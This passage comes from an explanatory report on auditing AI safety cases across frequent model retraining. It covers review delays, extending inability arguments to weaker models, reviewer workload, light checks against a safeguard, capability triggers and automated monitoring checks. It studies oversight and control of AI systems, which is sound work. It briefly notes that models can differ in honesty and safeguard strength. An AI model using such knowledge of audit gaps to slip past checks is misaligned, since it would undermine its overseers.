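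### Reviews that appear after the next model

Outside reviews take time, and developers keep working while reviewers write.

| Review | What it examined | Made public | What had changed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues on DeepMind's safety case | Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a case published in 2025 | April 2026 | The case's four-month period had ended |
| METR on automated research at Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, as described in February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | The stronger Claude Mythos Preview existed |
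| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | The system as it stood by 21 July 2026 | 22 October 2026 | OpenAI had expanded its monitoring and released GPT-6 Astra |

METR had tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March. It estimated that this version could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled human at least 16 hours, compared with about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. METR added the estimate to its public chart on the day it announced its review of Anthropic's argument.

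The review was still accurate, because METR limited its agreement to "Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model". Evidence about one version can extend to less capable versions because, if the danger comes from a model's ability to do research, a model with less of that ability should pose less danger. This reasoning does not support claims about Mythos Preview, which was Anthropic's strongest model in May.

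The rule also works only for arguments from inability. A weaker model can be less honest than a stronger one, or have a worse safeguard, so an auditor couldn't simply reword METR's verdict on research ability to cover honesty or safeguards. Before extending any conclusion to another model, an auditor should ask which property the argument relies on and whether the two models differ in it.

### Twelve checkpoints a year

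The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. Repeating that effort for a developer with twelve checkpoints to review each year would take 48 person-months, or four people working full time. Apollo's deeper, four-month assessment at OpenAI will take 24 person-months if its six team members work full time. Twelve such assessments a year would take 288 person-months, or 24 people working full time.

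A large AI company could afford either, although finding 24 qualified people who don't already work for a developer would be harder. The delay is a bigger problem than the cost. If a review takes three months and a new checkpoint appears every month, three newer checkpoints will exist by the time the review ends. Hiring more people allows more reviews at once, but it shortens each review only so much, because the reviewers still have to read the same documents and discuss them with each other.

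One answer is to run a light check on each checkpoint and a full review only if that check finds something. OpenAI's framework allows but does not require lighter evaluations when the company releases an updated model or has reason to believe that the risk has materially changed. Light checks catch large failures much more reliably than small ones. For the invented safeguard, a light check might consist of 50 fresh attempts. If retraining had raised the success rate to 5%, the check would produce at least one success about 92% of the time, compared with about 64% if the rate had risen to only 2%.

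Small failures can also accumulate. If the success rate starts at 0.3% and rises by a fifth with each retraining, it reaches about 2.7% after twelve retrainings, even though each increase is too small for a light check to detect. The auditor should therefore compare each new checkpoint with the last one that had a full review, and set a maximum number of checkpoints between full reviews.

The choice of trigger matters too. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability limit. They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies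 and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A retraining that improved only the model's reasoning might not set off a trigger based on perplexity alone.

Automated checks can run on every checkpoint, including the many that a developer never releases. They work well for facts such as whether the filter is identical or whether a known attack still fails, but they use computing power. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security. Automated checks also can't establish whether Ishida's estimate of the harm from fraud is still reasonable, and they won't find a kind of attack that nobody has programmed them to try.

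The developer could also retrain less often. With four retrainings a year instead of twelve, full reviews would take 16 person-months. Each retraining would probably be larger, so less of the old evidence would carry over. Useful repairs might also have to wait, unless the developer exempted urgent ones. Competition discourages this option, though companies do sometimes slow down. According to InfoCom, Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, for reasons it describes as unrelated to any safety incident. That delay is shorter than METR's review of the automated research argument, which took nine weeks from start to publication.

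A mixture seems best for the invented developer. It could run the automated checks on every checkpoint and have an outsider do one full review and eleven light checks a year. If a light check takes half a person-month, which is a guess, the total is 9.5 person-months. If two of the light checks lead to full reviews, the total rises to 17.5, still much less than 48. The developer can leave the old checkpoint in service until the new one passes, so a failed check delays an improvement but doesn't expose customers to an untested model. If the developer retrained because the old checkpoint had a dangerous fault, it would instead have to restrict the system while it tests the replacement.
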